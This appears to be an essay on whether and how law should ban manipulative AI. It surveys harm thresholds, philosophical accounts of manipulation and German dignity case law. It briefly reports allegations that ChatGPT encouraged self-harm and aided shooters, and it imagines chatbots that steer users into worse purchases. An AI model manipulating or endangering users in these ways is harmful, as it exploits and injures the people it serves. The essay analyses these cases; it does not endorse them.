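When Texas sued OpenAI in October 2026, it relied on laws other than the AI act. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports the attorney general's allegations that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and helped mass shooters. The AI act names self-harm and harm to others, but the petition's two counts allege violations of a consumer protection law and a children's online safety law, according to *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Texas may have chosen these laws because it is difficult to prove that OpenAI intended such outcomes. Although Texas alleges deaths, *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law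 Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) explains that the state reads the consumer law as covering deceptive practices even if no consumer relied on them or suffered harm.

### Small losses to many people

A harm test also needs a rule for adding up losses. The two chatbots below and all the figures are imaginary. Each chatbot steers its users into worse purchases. In this example, regulators may ban a chatbot only if it costs at least one person €1,000.

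| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| People who lose money | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Loss per person | €3 | €30,000 |
| Total loss | €3 million | €3 million |
| Does anyone lose €1,000 or more? | No | Yes |

The totals match, but the threshold catches only chatbot B.

This result has some merit. Someone who loses €30,000 can lose their home, while few people would notice losing €3, so equal sums need not be equally harmful. A threshold per person directs attention to the people who suffer most. But the two companies have equally strong motives to steer their customers if they keep what the customers lose. Chatbot A's users are also less able to protect themselves, since hardly anyone would sue over €3, and the company can keep the money if regulators ignore the loss too.

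Losses can also build up across companies. If a person uses 30 apps that each cost her €3 a month in this way, she loses €1,080 in a year. That is above the threshold, but each company is responsible for only €36 of it. The EU ban on manipulation also has a threshold, significant harm, so whether a practice is lawful there could depend on how officials add up losses.

### Replies to the problem of spread-out harm

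A harm theorist can add up the harm to everyone affected, without requiring that any one person's harm reach a threshold. The FTC did this in 1980, when it wrote that an injury may be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people". Both chatbots could then qualify for a ban.

The total is harder to measure, however. Investigators can find chatbot B's victims and read their bank statements. If chatbot A charges a hidden fee, they can find it in the billing records. But if it steers people towards slightly worse purchases, each loss is hard to distinguish from normal variation in spending. If monthly spending varied between users with a standard deviation of €100, a trial would need about 17,400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a €3 difference at the 5% significance level.

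Adding up small harms can also make trivial things look serious. A pop-up that takes ten seconds from each of a million people wastes almost 2,800 hours in total, yet few people would ban it. Regulators who do this must also add up small benefits, or they could justify banning almost any popular product.

Another reply is to count the risk of harm, which matters most when damage takes years to appear. Feinberg held that the more serious a possible harm is, the less likely it needs to be before lawmakers may act. Suppose chatbot B also has a million users, and nobody can predict which 100 will lose €30,000. Each user faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of that loss, so the expected loss per user is €3, the same as with chatbot A.

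Data leaks raise this problem because criminals may not use stolen information for years, if ever. *Exposure as Distortion* (2019) proposes that courts judge whether a leak is a substantial injury by how sensitive the information was and how widely it was exposed, with a burden of proof that shifts between the parties. Companies would then have a reason to invest in security before anyone suffered a loss.

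Under this proposal, courts would measure exposure to risk rather than damage. Estimates of a rare risk are difficult to refute. If chatbot B's risk were 1 in 10,000, there would still be about a 37% chance that none of 10,000 users had lost anything, so a clean record would not show that it was safe. And if experts disagree about whether the risk is 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000, the expected loss could be from 3 cents to €3. The FTC accepts a "significant risk of concrete harm" but rejects speculative harm, so officials have to decide which harms are too speculative to count.

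The remaining option is to recognise more interests, as Neuwirth and Migliorini do in *Unacceptable Risks in Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2023 discussion of the draft EU act. They point out that the law has always compensated only some kinds of loss, and that the list has grown before, as when human rights reasoning led courts to recognise harms to privacy. They argue that violations of fundamental rights and damage to society as a whole should also count. In their view, people need time when nobody is watching in order to take risks and make mistakes, and constant surveillance makes whole societies more anxious and less creative.

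Researchers can study anxiety, at least through surveys, but it is much harder to say how much unobserved time is worth or to weigh it against the convenience of a scoring system. Some would add autonomy to the list, which raises the same difficulty. Neuwirth and Migliorini go further and conclude that any practice that infringes a fundamental right must be considered harmful. Since the EU recognises dignity as a fundamental right, officials could then establish harm by legal argument alone, without showing that anyone was worse off in any other way. Duff's objection to widening the definition of harm applies here.

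Lawmakers could instead add only interests that researchers know how to measure. These would include an interest in sleep and in maintaining skills that people can test, such as mental arithmetic, but would exclude an interest in not being treated as a tool.

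## Why manipulation may be wrong when nobody is worse off

Many philosophers think manipulation is wrong mainly because it interferes with people's ability to make up their own minds. If they are right, a manipulator can wrong someone who ends up no worse off, or even better off. Lawmakers will probably leave out this interest in autonomy if they count only the interests that researchers can measure.

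Suppose Omar has put off a medical check-up for years. His friend Lena tells him she is terrified of doctors and will go for her own check-up only if he books one too. She isn't actually afraid. Omar goes to support her, and the doctor finds dangerously high blood pressure, which tablets bring under control. Omar has lost an afternoon and may have avoided a stroke, so Lena has not harmed him by Feinberg's definition. Many people would still think she owed him honesty.

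According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), few if any philosophers argue that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Few think it is always wrong, either. For example, an interrogator may surely manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where she hid a bomb in a city. A common view is that there is a presumption against manipulation, which stronger reasons can outweigh. Philosophers disagree much more about what manipulation is.

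### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". They contrast it with persuasion and coercion. A manager who wants her sales team to work late can persuade them by pointing out that more customers come on summer evenings, or by offering overtime pay. She can coerce them by threatening to fire anyone who refuses. Either way, the staff know what she is doing and can take it into account, which they could not do if they were unaware of her influence.

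This definition works well when the manipulator uses only true information. In one of the paper's examples, a martini lover who worries about his weight plans an evening of drinking. His friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he decides not to drink. The articles are accurate and the decision is better by his own standards, but he would feel manipulated if he learned why his friends had posted them.

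Defining manipulation as hidden influence works badly for guilt trips and nagging, because the target usually notices them. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing. Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are not manipulation. If the target cannot resist, they argue, the pressure is coercion, and if the target could resist but gives in, the decision is still the target's own. This keeps the definition consistent, but it excludes some of the most familiar examples of manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) calls the hidden influence view the most influential in the field, but treats hidden influence only as a good proxy because of guilt trips.

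The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has asked how much of an influence must be in the open. Smokers can see the gruesome picture on a cigarette packet, but few know the psychology that makes it effective. Susser and colleagues answer that smokers know enough because they know roughly why the picture is there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to require the pictures so that smokers would switch to alcohol.

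### Trickery and mistakes

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, for example, and emotions should suit the situation. This account fits Iago, who tricks Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. It also explains why an obvious guilt trip can be manipulative, since the target may feel more guilt than the situation calls for.

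Nagging is still a problem for the theory, because the teenager's parent may believe nothing false and feel nothing inappropriate. In 2025 Noggle broadened the theory to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake. One such mistake is acting against one's own better judgement, as the parent does by buying a phone while still thinking it a bad idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether all manipulative pressure works this way. If a worn-down parent reasonably decides that peace and quiet is worth the price of a phone, it is hard to say what mistake they have made.

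Lena's trick raises a different difficulty, because Omar's decision was a good one. Massimo Renzo, another philosopher, answers that manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to the reasons they have, and that one way to do so is to get someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason. Omar had an excellent reason to see a doctor, but he went because of a fear that Lena had invented.

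### Too little reflection

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), Sunstein argues that an influence is manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to reflect and deliberate, and more manipulative the less it does so. The definition also covers true statements framed to frighten. Suppose health officials warn people that skipping a precaution will triple their risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk would rise only from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Sunstein considers this mildly manipulative, though it might be justified if it saved enough lives.

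Without the word "sufficiently", Sunstein's definition would cover a friend who recommends a restaurant in a cheerful voice. But the word leaves the boundary vague, and Susser and colleagues object that deciding how much reflection is sufficient is a value judgement. They ask why a trick that the police are right to play on a kidnapper doesn't engage the kidnapper's judgement as much as it should. Sunstein intends the word to cover only how much reflection takes place, and treats justification as a separate question.

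The definition is harder to apply to choices that people seldom reflect on. Someone's taste for a particular food is mostly automatic, and a company might change it with vivid pictures. Sunstein acknowledges that this could be manipulation even though there was no deliberation to bypass, so the definition may not cover every case. In *Manipulation*, the 2025 book that develops these ideas, he doubts that any single definition is enough and offers two quite different ones.

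Suppose Lena had tried other methods. Applied to her, the definitions give different answers:

| What Lena does | Hidden influence | Noggle's faulty states and mistakes | Sunstein's insufficient reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about being afraid of doctors | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Secretly arranges for Omar to see accurate articles about heart disease | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Probably not manipulation |
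| Nags him openly until he gives in | Not manipulation | Manipulation only if he acts against his own judgement | Probably manipulation |

A law against manipulation would therefore cover different conduct depending on which definition lawmakers adopted.

### Influence that nobody intended

Susser and colleagues hold that only intentional influence can be manipulation, a requirement that is awkward to apply to software. A shop might use an algorithm that tests thousands of versions of a web page and keeps whichever sells the most. No designer chose the winning page, but it could exploit customers' anxieties in a way that most people would call manipulative if one had.

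Some philosophers would keep the requirement of intent and say that the software manipulates people only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation by a kind of negligence, in which the influencer does not care whether a method gives people good reasons for what they do. The shop could then be responsible for failing to check how the algorithm increased its sales. Franklin and colleagues favour a test under which a system has intent if its behaviour can be understood as the result of planning towards an objective. This test avoids the question of whether software has a mind, but regulators would still have to tell planning from chance.

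### Raz's argument that lost autonomy is a harm

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that manipulation invades autonomy. Susser and colleagues quote his description of an autonomous person as "part author of his own life". A person is only part author because family, culture and circumstances influence everyone. Unlike coercion, which reduces a person's options, manipulation leaves them unchanged but, in Raz's words, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals".

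Raz combined this with a version of Mill's harm principle. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For people in modern societies, living well includes shaping one's life through one's own choices.
2. Someone who loses autonomy is therefore worse off in that respect, even without losing money or health.
3. Manipulation reduces autonomy by distorting how people decide.
4. The state may therefore restrict manipulation in order to prevent harm.

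Raz keeps the rule that only harm justifies coercion but counts lost autonomy as harm. The argument is most convincing for serious or lasting manipulation, such as a years-long campaign to make a woman doubt her own memory so that she never leaves her husband. A customer still directs her own life after a shopping assistant secretly steers her to another tea. If lost autonomy is harmful because it makes a life go worse, she has suffered hardly any harm.

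Susser and colleagues care more about each decision. They call the infringement of autonomy the "deeper harm" of manipulation, beyond any loss of money. They also say that a person can be a victim even if she would have made the same choice anyway, because the manipulator still interfered with how she made it. To explain why this matters, they quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better. Unlike Scanlon, who would know if a decorator took over, the tea customer thinks she chose for herself.

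Sarah Buss, another philosopher, doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy. She points out that a manipulator usually relies on the target to make a choice, so the target can still choose. She also denies that autonomous people would reject all manipulation, since falling in love often involves a good deal of it. Defenders of the autonomy view can reply that false beliefs make it harder for people to achieve their own goals. This reply works when a seller misleads a buyer, but it doesn't work for Omar, because he presumably wanted to stay healthy and Lena's lie helped him do it.

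*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a response to Susser and colleagues, argues that whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy is a question for experiments. Researchers could tell shoppers how a website had steered them and ask whether they still stood by their purchases. If nearly all did, that would be some evidence that they had not lost autonomy. Supporters of the autonomy view might answer that the hidden influence is itself the loss, whatever people think of it later. The experiment could not then disprove their view, but they could no longer claim to describe an effect that manipulation has on people.

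### Sunstein's case from welfare

Sunstein argues against manipulation without treating autonomy as valuable in itself. He starts from Mill's observation that people usually know far more about their own situation, tastes and values than outsiders do. A manipulator prevents them from using this knowledge fully. The manipulator is also likely to have selfish motives, because someone who wanted to help could usually explain their reasons openly. A seller who manipulates customers into paying for something they don't want resembles a thief.

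Sunstein imagines a manipulator who knows everything relevant, never makes a mistake and cares only about the other person's welfare. Someone who values only welfare should celebrate this manipulator, unless people find out and hate being manipulated. Real manipulators are rarely like this, so people have good reason to distrust them. But if only welfare matters, the presumption against manipulation is a rule of thumb that usually works but has exceptions.

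Lena comes fairly close to the ideal. She wants nothing for herself, and she is right that Omar needs to see a doctor. The main risk is that she lacks relevant information. For example, Omar might have had a check-up last month without telling her. In the 2025 book, Sunstein accepts that a doctor or spouse who manipulates someone to reduce a serious health risk may be doing something good.

In *Evaluating Manipulation*, a chapter of the book, Sunstein (2025) discusses this argument alongside a Kantian one, which holds that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. Supporters of the two arguments can agree that manipulation is generally wrong, but they would disagree about Lena, because the Kantian objection applies even to a well-informed friend with good motives.

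Sunstein does not want the law to forbid all manipulation. It is common in advertising, politics and family life, it often does little damage, and the burdens of regulating it would usually outweigh the benefits. In another chapter of *Manipulation*, he discusses a legal right not to be manipulated and warns that it could be vague and too broad. He would therefore start with the worst practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. The victims in these examples lose money or time as well as autonomy, so a harm-based justification would support the same bans.

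### A compromise or an old position renamed

Autonomy provides a third justification for bans only if its loss matters apart from the consequences. If the loss matters only through its consequences, the autonomy argument is a harm-based justification combined with useful guidance about who usually knows best. Lena's lie is then permissible, perhaps even admirable, and the shop that steers a customer to another tea at the same price does nothing that could justify a ban, unless the practice leads to losses elsewhere.

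If every interference with a decision is a harm in itself, however well things turn out, then Lena and the shop have both harmed someone, and a harm test covers nearly every manipulative act that a dignity-based justification would condemn. But saying that Omar was harmed then adds little to saying that someone interfered with his decision, because nothing about how his life went afterwards could show that he was unharmed.

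The reasons for this second view are also close to Kant's. Renzo argues that manipulating a person for their own good still imposes an end on them. Lena makes Omar's health her aim but does not leave him free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Susser and colleagues note that one could restate their objection in Kantian terms, as a complaint about using people purely as means. The two justifications still differ in scope, because an argument from autonomy applies only where somebody's choices are at stake. It does not explain what is wrong with a secret tenant score that affects neither what the applicant decides nor what she can choose.

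Autonomy does allow a compromise if it is an interest that people can have more or less of. Losing some of it is then bad in itself, but a large enough gain can make up for the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. This briefly interferes with her autonomy but probably leaves her with much more of it. An honest method would have been better, but if there wasn't one, the friend's act may be justified. One could defend Lena in the same way, since a stroke might have limited Omar's choices far more than her lie did.

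Unlike Sunstein's welfare argument, this view holds that the tea customer has lost something even if she likes the new tea just as much. It also allows trade-offs, unlike a dignity-based justification that forbids them. Some philosophers reject it for that reason, holding that nobody may undermine a person's autonomy even to give that person more of it. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, Sunstein leaves open whether dignity is one component of welfare or a wholly independent value. If dignity is only a component of welfare, lawmakers can weigh it too.

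Lawmakers who accept the compromise have to judge how much autonomy a practice takes away. Susser and colleagues consider manipulation more worrying the more closely it targets an individual's weaknesses, and they think political decisions need more protection than purchases. On that basis, a legislature could ban a system that uses each voter's private fears to influence their vote while leaving the tea seller alone. But these criteria do not settle how to compare a small influence on millions of voters with the years-long manipulation of one wife.

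## How the German Constitutional Court applies the dignity guarantee

If dignity rules out trade-offs, someone has to decide which practices violate it. In Germany judges decide, because the constitution makes dignity binding law. The Federal Constitutional Court has applied the guarantee to household surveys, wiretaps, hidden microphones and the shooting down of hijacked aircraft, so its judgments are a good test of whether dignity can work as a legal rule.

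### The guarantee in Article 1(1)

Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution since 1949, declares human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. The drafters had recently lived through the Nazi dictatorship, and they protected the guarantee from later majorities. Parliament can change most of the Basic Law with two-thirds of the votes in both chambers, but Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the principles in Article 1. Only human beings can rely on the guarantee. The University of Bonn's *Grundrechte AP4*, lecture notes on fundamental rights, explains that companies and other legal persons cannot.

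Parliament may limit most other rights if the limit is proportionate. Judges ask whether a measure has a legitimate aim, whether it can help achieve that aim and whether a milder measure would work equally well. Finally, they compare the burden on people with the benefit. Suppose the police want to photograph everyone who enters a football stadium to identify a few violent fans. Judges might reject the plan if the police kept the pictures for ten years but accept it if the police deleted them the next morning.

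Article 1(1) has no clause that permits limits, so a measure that violates dignity is unconstitutional however much good it does. Under Article 2(2), by contrast, parliament can pass a statute authorising interference even with the right to life. Dignity cases are therefore entirely about what counts as a violation. A broad definition would outlaw much of ordinary government, while a narrow one would mean the guarantee prohibited very little.

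### The object formula

The law professor Günter Dürig proposed the best-known definition of a dignity violation in 1956. On his account, which clearly draws on Kant, the state violates dignity when it degrades a particular person to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. Dürig did not try to define human worth, because he thought it easier to recognise a violation. The words "replaceable quantity" suggest that officials also violate dignity when they treat people as interchangeable, so that losing one matters only because it reduces the total.

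Like Kant's principle, the formula forbids too much if judges take it literally. They would have to strike down taxation, because the state uses people for purposes they may not share when it makes them pay for policies they oppose. It does the same when it makes a witness give evidence against a friend.

### Questions about holidays

In the early 1960s, a woman in Bavaria refused to answer the 60 questions of the microcensus, a compulsory government survey of 1% of the population. The authorities fined her 100 marks. A local court asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether the state could require people to answer questions about their holidays, such as who in the household had been away for five days or more, where they went and how they travelled.

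In its *Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969*, the Federal Constitutional Court repeated that the state must not treat a person as a mere object. It added that the state would violate human dignity if it compulsorily registered and catalogued someone's entire personality, even in an anonymous survey, as if the person were "a commodity that can be analysed in every respect".

The holiday questions fell well short of this limit because they concerned people's outward behavior rather than matters that are secret by nature, and the law required officials to anonymize the answers. After finding no violation of dignity, the judges considered whether forcing people to answer was proportionate. They did not consider it excessive, because a few refusals could have spoiled the results.

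The limit is hard to apply because it concerns cataloguing a person's whole personality. Asking a single question does not do that, and the judges did not say how many questions would. More than 50 years later, Orwat and colleagues found that this threshold was still undefined.

### The 1970 wiretapping judgment

In 1968 parliament amended Article 10, which protects the privacy of letters and telephone calls. If surveillance was meant to protect the state or its democratic order, a statute could now allow officials never to tell the person concerned about it. The statute could also replace court review of the surveillance with review by a body chosen by parliament. The state of Hesse challenged the amendment, as did several judges and lawyers from Mannheim. Dignity was one of Hesse's arguments. The contents of the Federal Constitutional Court's wiretapping judgment (1970) list an expert opinion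 by Dürig.

The dignity argument resembles Waldron's point about hearings. Someone who never learns that the state has listened to her calls cannot give her side of the story or ask a judge to intervene, so she has no say in how officials treat her.

The majority rejected this argument by qualifying the formula. It wrote that general statements against treating a person as a mere object can only indicate the direction in which judges may find violations. People are often objects of the law, because they must obey it whatever their interests. For a violation, the state's treatment must also call into question a person's status as a subject or arbitrarily disregard their dignity. The majority concluded that the treatment had to express contempt for a person's worth, and that secret surveillance to defend democracy did not.

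The amendment therefore survived, but the judges struck down part of the implementing statute. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Klass and Others v. Germany*, that part ruled out telling people about the surveillance even when doing so would no longer endanger its purpose.

Three of the eight judges, Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970), dissented. They argued that the amendment was void and that the majority had upheld it only by reading limits into a clear text. They also rejected the requirement of contempt, arguing that the state must not treat a person as an object even with good intentions. They warned that if only contemptuous treatment counted, the guarantee would forbid little more than a return to torture, the pillory and the methods of the Third Reich.

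The dissenters had the better argument about motive. Officials can humiliate people while trying to serve the public good, and a test of contempt would excuse the officials who were surest they were right. Later judgments kept the majority's question about a person's status as a subject but did not require contempt to find a violation.

### The 1983 census

The 1983 census required everyone in West Germany to answer questions on subjects such as their religion, job, journey to work and rent, or pay a fine. Many normally law-abiding people objected. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*, the judges attributed this partly to misunderstandings about the census. They also noted that only experts could now fully understand what computers could do with the answers.

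The judges responded by recognising a new right, which they called informational self-determination. In principle, it lets people decide who may have their personal data and how others may use it. The judges derived it from Article 2(1), which protects the free development of one's personality, read together with the dignity guarantee.

The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that computers had made it possible for officials to store information indefinitely, retrieve it in seconds and combine it with other records into a profile that the person could not check. It concluded that no data could be assumed to be insignificant any more. People who suspect that officials are recording who attends a demonstration may stay at home, which reduces both their freedom and participation in democracy, even if nobody ever looks at the list.

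Parliament may restrict the new right, unlike dignity itself, for an overriding public interest if the statute is clear and proportionate and includes safeguards against abuse. The judges accepted nearly all the census questions on this basis but demanded better safeguards in how officials carried out the census. They also applied the limit from 1969 and found that the census did not catalogue people's personalities. They would have judged it differently if officials had been able to link the answers to sensitive records elsewhere, for example through a single identification number for each citizen.

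The judges did strike down three provisions on sharing the answers. One allowed officials to use the answers to correct local population registers. The other two let statistical offices pass individual records, without names, to ministries and municipalities. The judges found that all three violated the right of personality, so they again struck down nothing under the absolute rule. The new right applies whenever the state demands personal data, so it covers far more than the absolute rule, but it gives weaker protection.

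### Microphones in the home

In 1998 parliament amended the constitution again to let the police bug homes, which critics called the "major eavesdropping". The police could listen only if they suspected someone of a particularly serious crime and other methods would be futile or disproportionately difficult. Three judges normally had to approve the operation.

In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004*, the majority held that everyone has a core of private life that the state must not enter. This core includes the expression of feelings, sexuality and highly personal thoughts, whether someone is alone or with people they trust. The majority acknowledged that many people would put solving very serious crimes above a suspect's dignity, but held that the constitution bars the state from weighing one against the other.

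They then turned this principle into instructions that a police officer can follow:

- Officers must not listen when a suspect is alone or with close family or other confidants, unless there are specific signs that the conversation will be about crime.
- If they unexpectedly pick up something from the core of private life, they must stop listening and delete the recording.
- Nobody may use what they heard.

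If a suspect tells his wife that he is afraid of dying, the police are not allowed to listen, even in a murder investigation. But if he tells her where he hid the weapon, the conversation falls outside the protected core of private life because it refers directly to a crime.

The absolute protection covers only the core, and outside it the police may listen if the operation is proportionate. The majority therefore upheld the constitutional amendment but found parts of the ordinary legislation unconstitutional, and gave parliament until June 2005 to fix it. Some of the failures concerned dignity. According to *Bundesverfassungsgericht First Senate 1 BvR 2378/98*, Tony Weir's translation of the judgment, the statute did not do enough to stop officers from listening when a suspect was at home with family. Other failures concerned proportionality. For example, the statute's list of crimes included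 some that were not serious enough.

According to the same translation, surveillance also violates dignity if it is so long and comprehensive that the authorities can build up a picture of a person from their recorded movements and words. This is relevant to data as well as microphones. It restates the 1969 limit in a form that is easier to apply, because a court can look at how long the surveillance lasted and how much it recorded.

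Two judges, Jaeger and Hohmann-Dennhardt, thought the amendment itself was void. They pointed out that officers often cannot tell whether a conversation is intimate until they have heard some of it, so a rule that depends on the content of each conversation allows some intrusions into the core from the start. They would have presumed that conversations at home with family or close confidants were always protected. Their rule would be easier to apply and harder to break, but it would also protect relatives planning crimes together at home.

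### The Aviation Security Act

In January 2003, sixteen months after the attacks of 11 September, an armed man hijacked a small aircraft and circled over Frankfurt's banking district. He threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless the authorities let him phone the United States. Police evacuated the city centre and two fighter jets followed him. After half an hour it was clear that he was confused and acting alone. He landed after the authorities let him make the call.

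Parliament responded to both events with the Aviation Security Act of 2005. The air force first had to try to warn and redirect a hijacked aircraft. It could then force the aircraft off course, make it land or fire warning shots. If all this failed, section 14(3) allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot it down, but only if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop them. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006) records that four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged the provision, arguing that they flew so often that they could be among the victims.

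Suppose a hijacked aircraft with 150 passengers is ten minutes from a stadium that holds 50,000 people, and the passengers will die whether or not it is shot down. On Feinberg's test, the harm to each passenger from shooting it down is the loss of only ten minutes of life. Doing so would save thousands of people on the ground, so a purely harm-based calculation clearly favors it.

In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Federal Constitutional Court held that shooting down a hijacked plane violates the dignity of the passengers and crew. The court reasoned that the hijackers have already made these people helpless, and that the state also treats them as objects if it kills them "as a means to save others". The state would be deciding on its own whether they live, although they are victims whom it has a duty to protect. The court accepted that the purpose was to save lives, but held that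 this did not change its conclusion.

The judges considered several arguments for the provision. One was that passengers consent to the risk when they board, which the judges called "an entirely preposterous fiction". Another was that the passengers are part of the weapon. The judges said that anyone who argues this denies that the victims are human beings.

The argument that the passengers are doomed anyway is stronger, but the Federal Constitutional Court rejected it. The court held that a person's life and dignity have the same protection however little time is left. It also found that officials will rarely know that the passengers are doomed. An association of pilots had told the judges that fighter jets can approach only so far and that the hijackers' aims usually remain a guess until the end. The cabin crew's organisation added that the situation on board can change within seconds,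 for example if passengers overpower the hijackers.

For a defender of dignity, the reply from uncertainty is weaker than the reply from principle, because better information could remove the uncertainty. With a reliable video link to the cabin, the minister might know almost everything that matters, but the reply from principle would still apply.

Some people argued that citizens may have a duty to sacrifice themselves to save the community. The judges did not decide whether this duty exists, because they said it would not apply to a hijacking of this kind, which does not threaten the survival of the state. They also limited their ruling to situations outside war and left open whether a minister who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime.

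The hardest argument is that the people in the stadium also have dignity and a right to life, which the state must protect, and that they will die if it does nothing. The Federal Constitutional Court replied that officials can usually choose among many ways to protect people, but only among those the constitution permits. The duty not to kill innocent people is stricter than the duty to save them. This fits the view that killing is worse than letting die, and someone who rejects that view will not find the reply convincing.

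The judges reached a different result for an aircraft with only hijackers on board. Shooting it down does not turn them into mere objects, because the state is holding them responsible for what they chose to do and they can save themselves by giving up. The judges then applied proportionality and concluded that saving lives on the ground could justify killing the attackers. The result therefore depends on how the people on board came to be in danger, and can differ even when the number of deaths is the same.

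Apart from the violation of dignity, the judges held that the federal parliament had no power to let the armed forces use military weapons in such an emergency, so section 14(3) was void even for aircraft carrying only hijackers. In 2012 the full Court relaxed this limit to allow military weapons in disasters of exceptional scale. It did not change the ruling on dignity, which is now the main obstacle to a law that would permit the air force to shoot down aircraft with passengers aboard.

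The distinction between respecting and protecting dignity also affects bans on private companies. The strict prohibition in this case concerned killing by the state. When a company degrades its customers, the state must protect them, but parliament normally has wide discretion over how. Article 1(1) therefore gives German lawmakers a reason to ban a degrading product, but courts would seldom have grounds to order a ban if parliament preferred a milder rule.

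### Software that searches police data

The state of Hesse bought the program Gotham from the American company Palantir in 2017 and called it hessenDATA. It connects police databases that officers previously had to search one by one. These included law enforcement records, files on all kinds of police proceedings and data for future investigations. It also used records of telephone traffic and the contents of phones that police had seized. In 2018 Hesse passed a law to authorise the software. By December 2022 the police were using it in about 14,000 cases a year, and 2,099 people had access.

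Around 12,000 of those cases were precautionary, meaning officers were trying to prevent serious crimes without having to show a specific danger. Hamburg passed almost the same law but had never used it. Eleven people brought complaints against the two laws.

In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court held that the precautionary power was unconstitutional in both Hamburg and Hesse. It declared Hamburg's provision void but allowed Hesse to keep using its own until the end of September 2023 at the latest, under strict conditions. Officers had to suspect that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime and expect similar crimes that would endanger lives or the state. They also had to justify each search in writing and leave out data from the most intrusive sources, including bugged homes and tapped telephones.

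The court based its reasoning on informational self-determination. Collecting people's data affects them once, and processing it with the software affects them again because the software can produce new knowledge. Suppose a man reports a stolen bicycle and later sells a van to someone who turns out to belong to a gang. Each record is harmless on its own, but once the software connects them, the man may look like a gang member and officers may start to investigate him.

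The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the software served a legitimate aim and that no milder method would work as well. Hesse had pointed out that police had trouble sharing information during a series of murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU. But the power to use the software failed the last stage of the proportionality test. The court held that the more data the software may use and the more powerful its methods are, the stronger the reason for using it must be. If officers can create detailed profiles of people's movements, behaviour or relationships, there must be at least a "sufficiently identifiable danger" to something as weighty as human life. The legislature can set a lower threshold if it strictly limits the data and the methods.

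Hesse's software did not necessarily use artificial intelligence, but the law was broad enough to allow it. *Artificial intelligence in court*, by the Bavarian digitalisation research institute bidt, explains that the judges set their standards on the assumption that the police would use AI. The institute calls the case the first in which AI came before Germany's highest court.

### Why the judges weighed a data-mining tool

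The judges treated profiling as a serious interference that a strong enough reason can justify, and they did not ask whether the software turned people into objects. A defender of dignity might have expected a stricter ruling, because the judges noted that the software could come close to producing full profiles of people, which sounds much like the catalogue of a personality that the court condemned in 1969.

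The reason is partly procedural. The complainants argued mainly that the laws interfered disproportionately with the right to informational self-determination, and the judges found their complaints admissible only on the question of how serious a danger must be before the police may use the software. They did not rule on whether the safeguards were adequate for self-learning systems. The judgment therefore does not establish that a complete profile of a citizen would be lawful. The absolute limits of 1969 and 2004 still stand, and a state that tracked every part of its citizens' lives might well cross them.

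Even so, the ruling suggests that a powerful tool for analysing people does not violate dignity merely because of what it can do. A legislature can keep the tool if it narrows the data, restricts the methods or reserves the tool for real dangers. These limits resemble the AI Act's conditions for high-risk systems more than a ban. They are also less durable than a ban, since lawmakers can bring back the same software with better limits.

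The right to informational self-determination nevertheless differs from a harm test. The man with the bicycle can complain as soon as the software processes his data, even if no officer ever looks at the result and he loses nothing. But the state may defend the processing by pointing to the crimes it hopes to prevent. The right therefore covers harmless wrongs while permitting trade-offs, whereas arguments for dignity often cover harmless wrongs and rule out trade-offs.

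This may be the more useful model for most disputes about AI, because few AI systems do anything to people as serious as killing them with a missile. It offers little support for banning a practice regardless of its benefits. Lawmakers who want such a ban have to write it themselves, as the EU did with social scoring.

### Is the guarantee really absolute?

The legal philosopher Robert Alexy argues that judges weigh dignity as they weigh other rights, but not openly. In *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* (1985), he distinguishes two norms in Article 1(1), a rule that nothing can override and a principle that judges weigh against other principles to find out what the rule forbids. In his view, the guarantee looks absolute only because judges do this weighing before they announce a violation.

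Alexy can point to the wiretapping judgment, in which the court accepted secret surveillance partly because it protected democracy. He also cites a 1977 judgment on life imprisonment. The court held that a prisoner must have a realistic chance of release, but that the state does not violate his dignity by keeping him in prison as long as he remains dangerous. In both cases, the state's reason for a measure helped determine whether it violated dignity.

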